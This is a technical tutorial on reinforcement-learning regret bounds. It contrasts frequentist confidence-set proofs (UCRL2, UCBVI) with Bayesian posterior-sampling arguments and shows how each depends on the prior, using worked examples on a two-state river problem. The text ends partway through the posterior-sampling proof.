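# Confidence sets and posterior arguments in reinforcement-learning regret bounds, and how each depends on the prior

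## Regret, priors, and two kinds of interval

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, lands in a new situation and acts again. At first it does not know which actions bring the most reward, so it has to spend time finding out, and the reward it loses by not knowing is its regret. Theorists prove upper limits on this loss, called regret bounds, and most of their proofs are either frequentist or Bayesian. A frequentist proof assumes the agent faces one fixed, unknown environment and shows that regret stays below some limit whatever that environment is. A Bayesian proof starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face, and limits the average regret under that distribution.

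Bayesian proofs borrow many of their techniques from frequentist ones, and the resulting bounds often contain no term that depends on the prior. To see why, we need to distinguish whether "Bayesian" describes the algorithm, the proof or the quantity being studied, since one can be Bayesian without the others.

### Environments, policies and regret

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states and A actions. Taking an action in a state yields a random reward between 0 and 1 and moves the agent to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (in some versions also on the step number). In the episodic version the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, T = HK steps in all, and goes back to a starting state at the beginning of every episode. It knows S, A and H but not the reward and transition probabilities.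 A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state and every step of the episode. Its value function gives the total reward it collects on average from a given point to the end of the episode:

Vₕ(s) = E[ rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + r_H | state s at step h, policy π from there on ]

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, ran simulations on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which an agent can drift left with the current for a small reward or try to swim right, often failing, towards a much larger one. A two-state version can be solved by hand. The agent starts on the near bank and has three steps (H = 3). Resting there gives a reward of 0.2 and leaves the agent where it is. Swimming gives no reward and reaches the far bank with probability p, which is the only unknown. On the far bank, every action gives a reward of 1 and leaves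 the agent there.

We can find the best policy by working backwards. At step 3 a swim can no longer earn a reward, so an agent still on the near bank rests and gets 0.2. With p = 1/2, a swim at step 2 is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6, which beats the 0.4 from resting twice. A swim at step 1 is then worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3. An agent that rests throughout gets 0.6, so its regret is 0.7 in every episode. With p = 1/10, resting throughout still gets 0.6, but this is now the best possible, since swimming at steps 1 and 2 gets only about 0.45. The best plan never swims when p is below the break-even point of 1/8, but an agent that only rests never learns p.

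A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step. The agent repeatedly picks one of A arms, each with an unknown mean reward, so a policy is just a choice of arm. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and another has a mean reward of 0.5, the gap between them is 0.1, and every pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret. Actions in a bandit have no delayed consequences, which makes the proofs shorter. Some of the arguments for MDPs began as bandit arguments.

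### What each kind of regret averages over

Write V(π, M) for the value of policy π over a whole episode in environment M, and best(M) for a policy that maximises it. If the agent follows πₖ in episode k, its frequentist regret is

Regret(K, M) = E[ Σₖ ( V(best(M), M) − V(πₖ, M) ) | M ]

Here M stays fixed. The expectation runs over the luck of the rewards and transitions and over any random choices the algorithm makes. Bayesian regret takes one more average, over environments drawn from a prior φ:

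BayesRegret(K, φ) = E[ Regret(K, M) ], with M drawn from φ

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) defines the pair this way for bandits. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) leaves the frequentist quantity random and takes an expectation only for the Bayesian one. This suits the many frequentist theorems of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most f". Such a theorem also gives a bound on expected regret. An agent cannot lose more than T in T steps, so its expected regret is at most f + δT, and choosing δ = 1/T adds no more than 1.

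If an algorithm has regret at most B in every environment of some class, its Bayesian regret is also at most B for every prior on that class, because Bayesian regret is an average of regrets that are each at most B.

It does need a single B. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved that their algorithm UCRL2, which takes no prior and runs without episodic resets, has regret of at most 34·D·S·√(AT log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ in any MDP of finite diameter D. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. It varies between environments, so averaging the bound over a prior leaves the prior's mean diameter in the result. Osband and colleagues note that in the episodic setting, a simple modification of UCRL2 replaces D with the episode length. Every environment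 in the class shares that length, so the averaged bound does not depend on the prior.

Low Bayesian regret does not imply low regret in every environment. Take a prior that gives probability 0.999 to the river with p = 1/10 and 0.001 to the river with p = 1/2, and an agent that always rests. Over 1,000 episodes, its regret is 0 in the likely river and 700 in the unlikely one, so its Bayesian regret is only 0.7. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, notes that Bayesian guarantees hold in expectation over the prior, so the algorithm can still learn poorly in some hard environments. A weaker guarantee still holds for environments to which the prior gives positive probability.

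### One coin, three intervals

Both kinds of proof need a way to express the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, and a coin can illustrate the two ways they do this. Suppose a coin with unknown probability p of heads lands heads in 16 of 20 tosses.

A confidence set is a rule for turning data into a set of candidate values, together with a guarantee that holds before the data arrive: whatever the true p, the set will contain it with at least the stated probability. The actual probability of containing it is the set's coverage. Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a rule. If p̂ is the observed share of heads in n tosses, then for every p

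P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 20 gives ε = √(log 40 / 40) ≈ 0.304. The interval around p̂ = 0.8 then runs from 0.496 to 1.104. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this reduces to about 0.50 to 1.00.

A credible set starts from a prior, which Bayes' rule combines with the data to give a posterior distribution. Any set that holds 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible set. The convenient priors for coins are the Beta(a, b) distributions, which act like a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails from earlier tosses, so the posterior after 16 heads and 4 tails is Beta(a + 16, b + 4). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), leads to Beta(17, 5), and cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves the interval from 0.58 to 0.92. A Beta(50, 50) prior, which expresses a firm belief that the coin is close to fair, leads to Beta(66, 54) and an interval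 from 0.46 to 0.64, which excludes the observed share of heads, 0.8.

| Interval | After 16 heads in 20 | Coverage if p = 0.5 | Coverage if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 95% | 0.50 to 1.00 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.58 to 0.92 | 96% | 96% |
| Credible, Beta(50, 50) prior | 0.46 to 0.64 | 100% | 0% |

Hoeffding's interval doesn't depend on the prior, but the credible intervals do. The coverage columns show the drawback of each approach. Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary, but its guarantee holds for every coin. The Beta(50, 50) interval is narrow, but it never contains p when p = 0.8, because even 20 heads in 20 tosses would raise its upper end only to about 0.67. Averaged over coins drawn from Beta(50, 50), which almost never have p near 0.8, it does contain p exactly 95% of the time.

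Coverage therefore behaves like regret: Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, point out that a procedure with 95% coverage at each fixed parameter value also has 95% coverage over a series of different problems. The reverse can fail even under a mild prior. Their example is a slightly modified credible interval for 50 coin tosses, based on a standard uninformative prior. Its coverage is close to 95% on average over neighbouring values of p, but drops to 88.4% at p = 0.049. They argue that average coverage is what matters in practice, because people use the procedure on problems with different values of p. That argument is weaker for an agent that will only ever face one environment.

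### Optimism and posterior sampling

Given a prior, finding the algorithm with the lowest Bayesian regret is a well-defined optimisation problem, "merely a computational problem" in the words of Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*. The computation is hopeless for anything beyond toy examples, as Osband and Van Roy note, so researchers study simpler algorithms and ask how much regret these incur. Two of them dominate the theory. Optimism works from a confidence set, which here is a set of whole environments:

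```
OPTIMISM
input: a rule that turns data into a confidence set
for each episode:
    C  = confidence set from all data so far
    choose policy π and environment M' in C
        that together make V(π, M') as large as possible
    follow π for one episode and record the data
```

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which bandit researchers call Thompson sampling, works from a prior:

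```
POSTERIOR SAMPLING
input: a prior
for each episode:
    draw one environment M' from the posterior
        given all data so far
    π  = best policy for M'
    follow π for one episode and record the data
```

Optimistic algorithms have to search over policies and environments at once, while posterior sampling solves a single, fully specified MDP per episode. Sampling that MDP from the posterior may be hard if the prior is complicated.

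Suppose the first three swims in the river example all fail. Hoeffding's 95% upper limit for p is then 0.78, far above the break-even point of 1/8, so the optimistic agent swims again. Under a uniform prior the posterior is Beta(1, 4), and the probability that p > 1/8 is (7/8)⁴ ≈ 0.59. The posterior-sampling agent swims with that probability and otherwise rests for the episode. If every swim keeps failing, the posterior-sampling agent's chance of swimming again falls below 5% after 22 failures in total, whereas the optimistic agent, using the same 95% rule throughout, stops swimming after 119.

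Most of that difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for probabilities near zero. With an exact binomial interval, the optimistic agent would stop after 28 failures. An optimistic algorithm's performance is therefore limited by the quality of its confidence sets, whereas posterior sampling doesn't construct any. Osband and Van Roy blame loose sets for much of the poor performance of existing optimistic algorithms. In the RiverSwim simulations of Osband and colleagues, with episodes of 20 steps, PSRL had a total regret of about 69 over 10,000 steps, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2. These are averages of 20 runs in one small environment, so the ratio may not be typical. The figures estimate frequentist regret because RiverSwim is a fixed environment, not a draw from the prior that PSRL used.

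### Three questions about a regret bound

PSRL uses a prior and UCRL2 does not, but whether an algorithm uses a prior is separate from the kind of regret under study. Kveton, Katariya and colleagues (2023), working on Bayesian bandits, distinguish the prior's role in the objective from its role as side information for the learner. UCRL2 has no such side information, but one can still average its regret over any prior. Conversely, one can study the frequentist regret of an algorithm that uses a prior. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) studies Bayes-UCB, a bandit algorithm that ranks arms by quantiles of their posterior distributions, and proves that its frequentist regret is asymptotically optimal for a large class of priors. In such results the prior is a component of the algorithm, like a tuning parameter, and there is no assumption that the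 environment was drawn from it.

A Bayesian regret bound for posterior sampling normally assumes at least that the environment is drawn from the prior the algorithm uses. Russo and Van Roy relax this assumption, but their bound then includes a factor that grows with the mismatch between the two priors. The sharper PSRL bound of Osband and Van Roy also requires independent Dirichlet priors (which generalize the Beta to more than two outcomes) on the transition probabilities, so observing transitions from one state-action pair gives no information about those from any other. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound without this condition, for priors that correlate rewards and transitions in any way.

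Regret bounds can be prior-free or prior-dependent, terms taken from the title of Bubeck and Liu's paper. Their prior-free bound shows that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling with A arms and T pulls is at most 14√(AT) for every prior over reward distributions on [0, 1]. A prior-dependent bound changes with some property of the prior. Li and Luo (2024), in *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation*, proved one for PSRL that includes the prior's variance.

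| Result | Prior in the algorithm? | Condition on the prior | Prior in the bound? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2 | No | Not applicable | No | Frequentist |
| Kaufmann, Bayes-UCB | Yes | Belongs to a large class | Not in the leading term | Frequentist |
| Osband and colleagues, PSRL | Yes | None | No | Bayesian |
| Osband and Van Roy, PSRL | Yes | Independent Dirichlet | No | Bayesian |
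| Goo and Hong, PSRL | Yes | None | No | Bayesian |
| Bubeck and Liu, Thompson sampling | Yes | None | No | Bayesian |
| Li and Luo, PSRL | Yes | Independent across steps | Yes, its variance | Bayesian |

The prior can greatly affect performance even when the regret bound doesn't depend on it. If Thompson sampling starts with a prior that puts probability 1 on the true bandit, it picks the best arm from the first pull and its regret is zero, but the bound is still 14√(AT). The bound has to hold for the worst prior, and for most priors the regret is well below it. Li and Luo attribute the absence of the prior from earlier PSRL bounds to the method of proof, which carries a frequentist concentration bound over into a Bayesian interval. They call this "essentially a prior-free argument".

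## From a concentration inequality to a regret bound for every environment

Jaksch and colleagues proved their bound for UCRL2 using what Osband and Van Roy describe as the general recipe for optimistic algorithms. It has four steps: build confidence sets that contain the true environment with high probability, split each episode's regret into two parts, use optimism to discard one part, and bound the other by counting visits. We work through the recipe for an episodic version of UCRL2, in an environment whose transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode.

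### Confidence sets for rewards and transitions

Suppose the agent has taken action a N times in state s. It then has an average reward r̂ and, for every state s', the fraction p̂(s') of those times that led to s'. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of r̂ as it did for the coin, with N observed rewards in place of n tosses.

The error in p̂ consists of S numbers, one for each possible next state. UCRL2 measures it by the L1 distance, ‖p̂ − p‖₁ = Σ |p̂(s') − p(s')|, which is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 2. Jaksch and colleagues take the matching inequality from Weissman and co-authors:

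P( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−Nε²/2)

This also follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose each next state has a sign v(s') of +1 or −1. With the right choice of signs, the sum Σ v(s')(p̂(s') − p(s')) equals the L1 distance. For any choice fixed in advance, the sum is the error of an average of N numbers that are each +1 or −1, so by Hoeffding's inequality it reaches ε with probability at most exp(−Nε²/2). Of the 2^S possible choices, all plus and all minus always give zero because p̂ and p both sum to 1. The L1 distance can therefore reach ε only if at least one of the other 2^S − 2 sums does. The probability of that is at most the sum of their individual probabilities (the union bound), which is at most (2^S − 2) exp(−Nε²/2).

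With S = 6 states, N = 100 visits and a 5% chance of failure, the L1 radius comes to about 0.38.

### Visits that the agent chooses

The agent needs these guarantees for all state-action pairs and all episodes at once. It also chooses where to go based on what it has seen, so N is random, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes a number of draws fixed in advance. For example, if an agent tosses a fair coin once, stops after tails, and tosses once more after heads, its observed share of heads is 0 half the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The average share is 0.375 rather than 0.5, and among runs that end after one toss, the share is always 0.

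We can get around this by imagining that each state-action pair has a list of outcomes, drawn before learning starts, and that each visit uncovers the next entry. The agent's choices determine how many entries it uncovers but cannot change their values. For any fixed n, the first n entries are independent draws, so both inequalities apply to them. If the inequalities hold simultaneously for every n from 1 to T, they hold for whatever n the agent reaches.

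By the union bound, it is enough to divide the total failure probability δ among the SA pairs, the T possible counts and the two inequalities, which leaves δ/(2SAT) for each. Write L = ln(4SAT/δ). The widths

reward width = √(L / 2N)

transition width = √(2SL / N)

then hold everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. For a pair without any visits we put N = 1, which makes the widths too large to exclude anything. The confidence set Cₖ for episode k contains every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within these widths of the estimates.

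The extra protection widens the confidence set only modestly, because the failure probability enters through a logarithm. With two actions and T = 10,000 in the example above, dividing the 5% among 12 pairs and 10,000 counts raises the L1 radius from 0.38 to 0.61. UCRL2 uses rounder constants. Its radius at step t is √(14S log(2At/δ)/N), or about 3.4 for the same numbers. Since the L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, UCRL2 at that step rules out no transition probabilities for a pair with fewer than about 285 visits. The rounding leaves the growth rate of the regret bound unchanged, but it makes the algorithm explore for longer.

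### What optimism removes

Let M be the true environment, and let πₖ and Mₖ be the policy and environment that the optimistic agent picks in episode k. UCRL2 finds πₖ and Mₖ by computing values much as one would for a known MDP, except that for each state and action it shifts as much probability as the L1 radius permits from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

Adding and subtracting the value that the agent expects to get splits the regret of the episode:

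```
V(best(M), M) − V(πₖ, M)
    =  [ V(best(M), M) − V(πₖ, Mₖ) ]     optimism term
     + [ V(πₖ, Mₖ) − V(πₖ, M) ]          overestimate
```

If Cₖ contains M, the agent could have picked the policy best(M) together with the environment M. It picked the pair with the highest value, so V(πₖ, Mₖ) is at least V(best(M), M) and the optimism term is at most 0. The regret is therefore no larger than the overestimate. This helps because the only policy the overestimate involves is πₖ, which the agent is about to run and collect data on, whereas it may never have tried best(M).

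We can check this on the two-state river with p = 1/10. After three failed swims, Hoeffding's 95% upper limit on p is 0.784. The optimistic agent plans to swim at steps 1 and 2 and expects to earn 1.747. This plan actually earns 0.452 on average, while resting would earn 0.6. The optimism term is 0.6 − 1.747 = −1.147 and the overestimate is 1.747 − 0.452 = 1.295, so their sum is the true regret, 0.148. Dropping the optimism term leaves a valid bound, but here that bound is almost nine times the true regret.

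### One-step errors along the visited path

The overestimate compares two values over a whole episode, while the confidence set only limits errors in single steps. To connect them, write Vₕ for the value function of πₖ in the true environment and Uₕ for its value function in Mₖ. Let r and p be the true mean reward and transition probabilities for the action that πₖ takes in state s, and let rₖ and pₖ be their counterparts in Mₖ. Then

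U₁(s) − V₁(s) = (rₖ − r) + Σ (pₖ(s') − p(s')) U₂(s') + Σ p(s') (U₂(s') − V₂(s'))

The last sum is the same difference one step later, averaged over the true transitions. We can expand it in the same way, and again at each later step until the episode ends. As Osband and colleagues show, the overestimate therefore equals the expected sum, along the path that the agent takes in the true environment, of the one-step Bellman errors

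(rₖ − r) + Σ (pₖ(s') − p(s')) Uₕ₊₁(s')

In the river, only p is unknown, and the optimistic agent overstates it by 0.684. At step 1, reaching the far bank is worth 2 in the optimistic environment and staying on the near bank is worth 0.827, so the Bellman error is 0.684 × 1.173 = 0.802. At step 2, the corresponding values are 1 and 0.2, so the error on the near bank is 0.547. In the true river, the agent is still there with probability 0.9, so this step contributes 0.493. The total is 1.295, as before.

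This identity holds on average, so Jaksch and colleagues also have to account for randomness in the transitions to get a bound that holds with high probability. The deviations from the average have mean zero given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, bounds their sum in the episodic case by a term of order H√T, up to logarithms.

Now the confidence sets come in. If Cₖ contains both M and Mₖ, each lies within one width of the estimates, so they differ from each other by at most two widths. The transition part of the Bellman error is at most ‖pₖ − p‖₁ times the largest absolute value of Uₕ₊₁. All values lie between 0 and H. Subtracting H/2 from all of them leaves the sum unchanged, because pₖ and p both sum to 1, and it reduces the largest absolute value to H/2. Hence

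Bellman error ≤ 2√(L/2N) + (H/2) · 2√(2SL/N) = √(2L/N) + H√(2SL/N)

In the original UCRL2, the diameter D plays the role of H. From any state, the agent can reach the most valuable state within D steps on average, and it loses at most one unit of reward per step while getting there. Values in the optimistic environment therefore differ by at most D.

### Counting visits

What remains is to add up 1/√N over all T steps. Suppose for the moment that the agent updates N at every step and counts the current visit. A pair with n visits in total then contributes

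1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n

The visit counts of all SA pairs add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of their square roots is at most √(SAT), with equality when the agent visits every pair equally often. The sum of 1/√N is therefore at most 2√(SAT), however the agent moves. If the environment keeps the agent away from some pairs for a long time, those pairs add nothing to the sum during that time.

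The agent actually recomputes its confidence set only between episodes, so N can be out of date by up to H visits. Osband and colleagues treat the steps at which N is at most H separately. Each pair has at most 2H such visits, and a one-step error is never more than H, so these steps add at most 2H²SA to the regret bound in total. At all other steps the current count is at most twice N, so using N raises the sum by a factor of at most √2. UCRL2 instead starts a new episode as soon as the visits to some pair have doubled.

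Putting the pieces together, with δ = 1/T so that failures of the confidence sets add at most 1, we get

expected regret ≤ 4HS√(ATL) + 4√(SATL) + 2H²SA + 1

As T increases, the first term dominates, so the regret is of order HS√(AT) up to logarithmic factors in every environment with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero.

The bound is far from tight for small T. With S = 6, A = 2 and H = 20, as in the RiverSwim simulations, the first term is about 320,000 at T = 10,000. An agent cannot lose more than 10,000 in that time, and UCRL2 lost about 1,260. The first term is smaller than T only after about 17 million steps.

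### Where the factor √S is lost

The factor S in HS√(AT) is the product of two factors of √S. One comes from spreading the visits over SA pairs, and no algorithm can avoid it. The other comes from the L1 radius, which grows like √S because the union bound covers almost 2^S choices of signs.

The example with 100 visits, H = 20 and a 5% chance of failure shows how much this loosens the bound. The L1 radius of 0.38 allows an error of up to 7.5 in the average value of the next state, or 3.8 after centring the values around H/2. If a value function V is fixed before the agent collects any data, then Σ (p̂(s') − p(s')) V(s') is the error in an average of 100 numbers between 0 and 20, and Hoeffding's inequality limits it to 20 × √(ln 40 / 200) ≈ 2.7, regardless of the number of states.

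| Bound on the error in the next state's average value | S = 6 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 radius × H | 7.5 | 24.1 |
| L1 radius × H/2 (centred values) | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Hoeffding, one fixed value function | 2.7 | 2.7 |

With 100 states, the uncentred L1 bound exceeds 20, which is the largest possible error. The L1 bound covers every value function the agent could compute, while Hoeffding's inequality only has to cover a single one.

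The Bellman error contains the value function Uₕ₊₁, which the agent computed from the same data as p̂, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed V doesn't apply. If a lucky run of transitions makes some state look both valuable and easy to reach, the errors in p̂ and Uₕ₊₁ reinforce each other. Jaksch and colleagues use the L1 distance because it works for any U, including one that depends on the data.

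### Bounding errors along the optimal value function

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid most of this cost. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), doesn't build a set of environments. It works backwards from the last step with the estimated transition probabilities and adds a bonus b to each action's value, with larger bonuses for rarely tried actions:

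Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p̂(s') Uₕ₊₁(s') + b(s, a)

Uₕ(s) is the largest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions, and the agent takes the action that attains it. UCBVI also caps each Q at H and prevents it from rising from one episode to the next. For simplicity, Azar and colleagues assume the agent knows the rewards. The bonuses must be large enough that Uₕ is at least V*ₕ, the best achievable value in the true environment, at every state and step. This provides the optimism required for the proof, but Goo and Hong point out that the values Uₕ need not be the optimal values of any single MDP in a confidence set.

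The key step is to split the transition error in two:

Σ (p̂ − p) U = Σ (p̂ − p) V* + Σ (p̂ − p) (U − V*)

The agent doesn't know V*, but the true environment fixes it before any data arrive. Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the V* part by a term of order H√(L/N), with no factor of √S. A bonus of the same size, 7HL/√N in the paper, is enough to guarantee optimism.

The part with U − V* still depends on the data, but it shrinks as the agent learns. Azar and colleagues bound the error of each p̂(s') separately with Bernstein's inequality, which gives narrower limits than Hoeffding's when the variance is small. For next states that the agent has reached often enough, the relative error of p̂(s') is at most 1/H, so these states add at most 1/H of the next step's overestimate to the current one. Over an episode, these increases multiply the total by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than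 e ≈ 2.72. The rarer next states contribute an error of order SH²L/N. The sum of 1/N over repeated visits grows logarithmically, so the total error from these rarer states is of order H²S²A up to logarithms.

With the Hoeffding-type bonus, the regret is thus of order H√(SAT) for large T. The second factor of √S now appears only in a term that hardly grows with T.

### Variance-sensitive bonuses

A gap of a factor of √H remains. The Hoeffding-type bonus allows for the next state's value to be anything from 0 to H at every step. But all the steps belong to one episode, whose total reward is at most H, so if the next state's value varies a lot at one step, it cannot vary as much at the others.

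By the law of total variance, for a fixed policy with known rewards, the expected sum of the variances of the next state's value over an episode equals the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². Bounding each of the H variances separately by H² would give H³. With H = 20, the total reward lies between 0 and 20, so its variance is at most 100, or 5 per step on average. For a next-state variance of 5, Bernstein's inequality limits the error after 100 visits to about 0.9, compared with 2.7 from Hoeffding's inequality.

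The more refined version of UCBVI therefore uses a bonus whose main term is √(8L · Var/N), where Var is the variance of the next state's value. Summing over all steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ √(Var/N) ≤ √( Σ Var · Σ 1/N )

Over K episodes the variances add up to at most about KH² = HT, and the sum of 1/N is of order SA times a logarithm. The result is of order √(HSAT).

The true variance depends on the unknown p and V*, so UCBVI estimates it from p̂ and its own optimistic values U. U may vary less across next states than V* does, which would make the bonus too small to guarantee optimism, so Azar and colleagues add a further bonus to cover the difference. To show that this suffices, they first use a regret bound for the earlier episodes to prove that U is close to V* at states with many visits, and then work backwards through the steps of the current episode.

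The final bound is of order √(HSAT) when T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. For S = 6, A = 2 and H = 20, the condition on T requires at least about 3.5 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) rechecked the proof and found that the original theorems omit the factor e from the compounding argument, and that the version with Hoeffding-type bonuses needs T to be at least H²S³A, which is H times the published figure. Neither correction changes the growth rates. They also tightened the constants, which reduced the main term of the variance-sensitive bonus by a factor of √2. On a five-state RiverSwim with H = 10, this nearly halved the regret, even though it left the growth rate unchanged.

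### The best possible rates

A lower bound shows how much of the remaining regret is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(DSAT) for environments with diameter D. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives complete proofs of lower bounds for the episodic setting.

Their hard environments are in effect bandit problems. The agent starts in a waiting state, decides when to leave, walks down a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action there. It then lands in a good state or a bad state and stays there for the rest of the episode. Each has probability ½, except that one action at one leaf raises the chance of the good state by a small ε. The bad state gives no reward, and the good state gives 1 per step, but only from a fixed step of the episode onwards, so an agent that waits before leaving misses no reward.

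A rough calculation gives the rate. If the good action works at any step, the agent has about SA candidates to test, so in K episodes it can try each about K/(SA) times. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, so a difference of ε = √(SA/K) can go unnoticed. An agent that misses the good action loses about εH in reward per episode, or H√(SAK) = √(HSAT) over K episodes. If the good action works only at one particular step, there are about HSA candidates, and the same calculation gives H√(SAT).

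| Transition probabilities | Lower bound | Matching upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | √(HSAT) | UCBVI, once T ≥ H³S³A and SA ≥ H |
| May change from step to step | H√(SAT), or T if smaller | Zhang and colleagues, for any number of episodes |

These are the minimax rates up to constants and logarithms. The √(HSAT) lower bound also holds only once T is large enough. The UCRL2-style bound of HS√(AT) exceeds √(HSAT) by a factor of √(HS), and UCBVI closes this gap for large T.

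*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves the upper bound for changing transition probabilities. Earlier algorithms reached the rate only after a long initial period. UCBVI needed about S³AH³ episodes in this setting, and the best earlier results needed the smaller of SAH⁵ and S³AH. Zhang and colleagues removed the initial period by modifying an existing optimistic algorithm, MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), and finding a new way to handle the dependence between estimated transitions and estimated values. The better guarantee does not imply better performance at realistic scales. In the RiverSwim experiment of Drago and colleagues, MVP's regret was still growing roughly in proportion to the number of episodes when UCBVI's had begun to level off.

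These upper bounds all treat the environment as fixed. Hoeffding's inequality, the L1 inequality, Bernstein's inequality and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality all bound the probability of misleading data when r and p are fixed. UCBVI relies on this directly, since V* is a fixed function only if the environment is fixed. The remaining steps, optimism and visit counting, are inequalities that hold for any sequence of data, so no step of the proof uses a prior. If we draw the environment from a prior, the argument applies unchanged to each environment that the prior can produce, and the widths depend only on visit counts, observed data and the chosen δ. This remains true when the same sets are used to analyse posterior sampling. Confidence sets built from a prior could be narrower, but their coverage in each fixed environment would need a separate proof.

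## How the same confidence sets bound the regret of posterior sampling

An optimistic agent's estimate of the optimal value, the expected reward of the best policy, is at least as high as the true value whenever its confidence set contains the true environment. A posterior-sampling agent lacks this guarantee because it may sample an environment that looks worse than the true one and ignore the best policy for a whole episode. Osband and colleagues replaced optimism with the fact that the optimal value in the sampled environment equals the true optimal value on average. The rest of their proof uses the same confidence sets and counting argument as the proof for UCRL2.

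### One distribution for the true and the sampled environment

Let M be the true environment, drawn from the prior, and let Mₖ be the environment that PSRL draws at the start of episode k. Write dataₖ for everything the agent has observed by then. For any function g that dataₖ determines,

E[ g(M) | dataₖ ] = E[ g(Mₖ) | dataₖ ]

To prove this, suppose the prior allows finitely many environments m, and let w(m) be the posterior probability that M = m given dataₖ. PSRL draws Mₖ from the same posterior, so Mₖ also equals m with probability w(m). Given dataₖ, the expected values of g(M) and g(Mₖ) are therefore both Σ w(m) g(m). For a continuous prior, an integral replaces the sum. Averaging over the data gives E[g(M)] = E[g(Mₖ)].

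The identity requires that the environment be drawn from the agent's prior and that the agent sample from the exact posterior. Even then, M and Mₖ can differ a lot early in learning, when they are two draws from a wide posterior.

The function g must not depend on the current draw. For example, g(M') = V(πₖ, M') doesn't qualify, because πₖ is the best policy for Mₖ and so depends on the draw. If the identity covered this function, πₖ would earn as much on average in the true model as in Mₖ, and the Bayesian regret would be zero.

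Li and Luo show that the agent's past random choices carry no information about M beyond what the observations already contain, so conditioning on them does not change the posterior. The confidence sets of Goo and Hong can therefore use posterior draws from earlier episodes, but not the draw for the current episode.

### The optimal values cancel on average

We can split the regret of episode k exactly as in the proof for optimism:

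```
V(best(M), M) − V(πₖ, M)
    =  [ V(best(M), M) − V(πₖ, Mₖ) ]     difference in optimal values
     + [ V(πₖ, Mₖ) − V(πₖ, M) ]          overestimate
```

Since πₖ = best(Mₖ), the first bracket is g(M) − g(Mₖ), where g(M') = V(best(M'), M'). By the identity, its mean is zero, so the expected regret equals the expected overestimate. The bracket can still be positive in any particular episode, whereas in the optimistic case it was at most zero whenever the confidence set contained M.

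The two-state river with three steps shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the prior gives probability ½ each to p = 1/10 and p = 1/2. Resting is best when p = 1/10 and earns 0.6, while swimming at steps 1 and 2 is best when p = 1/2 and earns 1.3. In the first episode, the four combinations of true and sampled values of p are equally likely.

| True p | Sampled p | Regret | Difference in optimal values | Overestimate |
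|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 1/2 | 0.148 | −0.7 | 0.848 |
| 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.212 | 0 | 0.212 |

Data from later episodes change w, the posterior probability that p = 1/2, but the two mismatched rows always each have probability w(1 − w), so their differences of −0.7 and 0.7 still cancel.

The cancellation occurs only on average over both rivers. If p is 1/2, the agent's expected regret in the first episode is 0.35 and its expected overestimate is zero. The agent that wrongly draws p = 1/10 rests and earns exactly the 0.6 it expected, so it has no sign that it could earn more. A bound on the overestimate therefore limits regret only after averaging over the prior, whereas the corresponding bound for UCRL2 holds in each river separately.

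### Coverage passes to the sampled environment

The overestimate is the difference between one policy's values in two environments. As in the optimistic proof, it equals the expected sum of one-step Bellman errors along the path the agent takes, and these errors are small if both environments lie in the confidence set Cₖ. An optimistic agent chooses Mₖ from Cₖ, but PSRL draws Mₖ without using any confidence set.

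The identity fills this gap too. The data determine Cₖ, so we can let g(M') be 1 if M' lies outside Cₖ and 0 otherwise. This gives

P( Mₖ outside Cₖ | dataₖ ) = P( M outside Cₖ | dataₖ )

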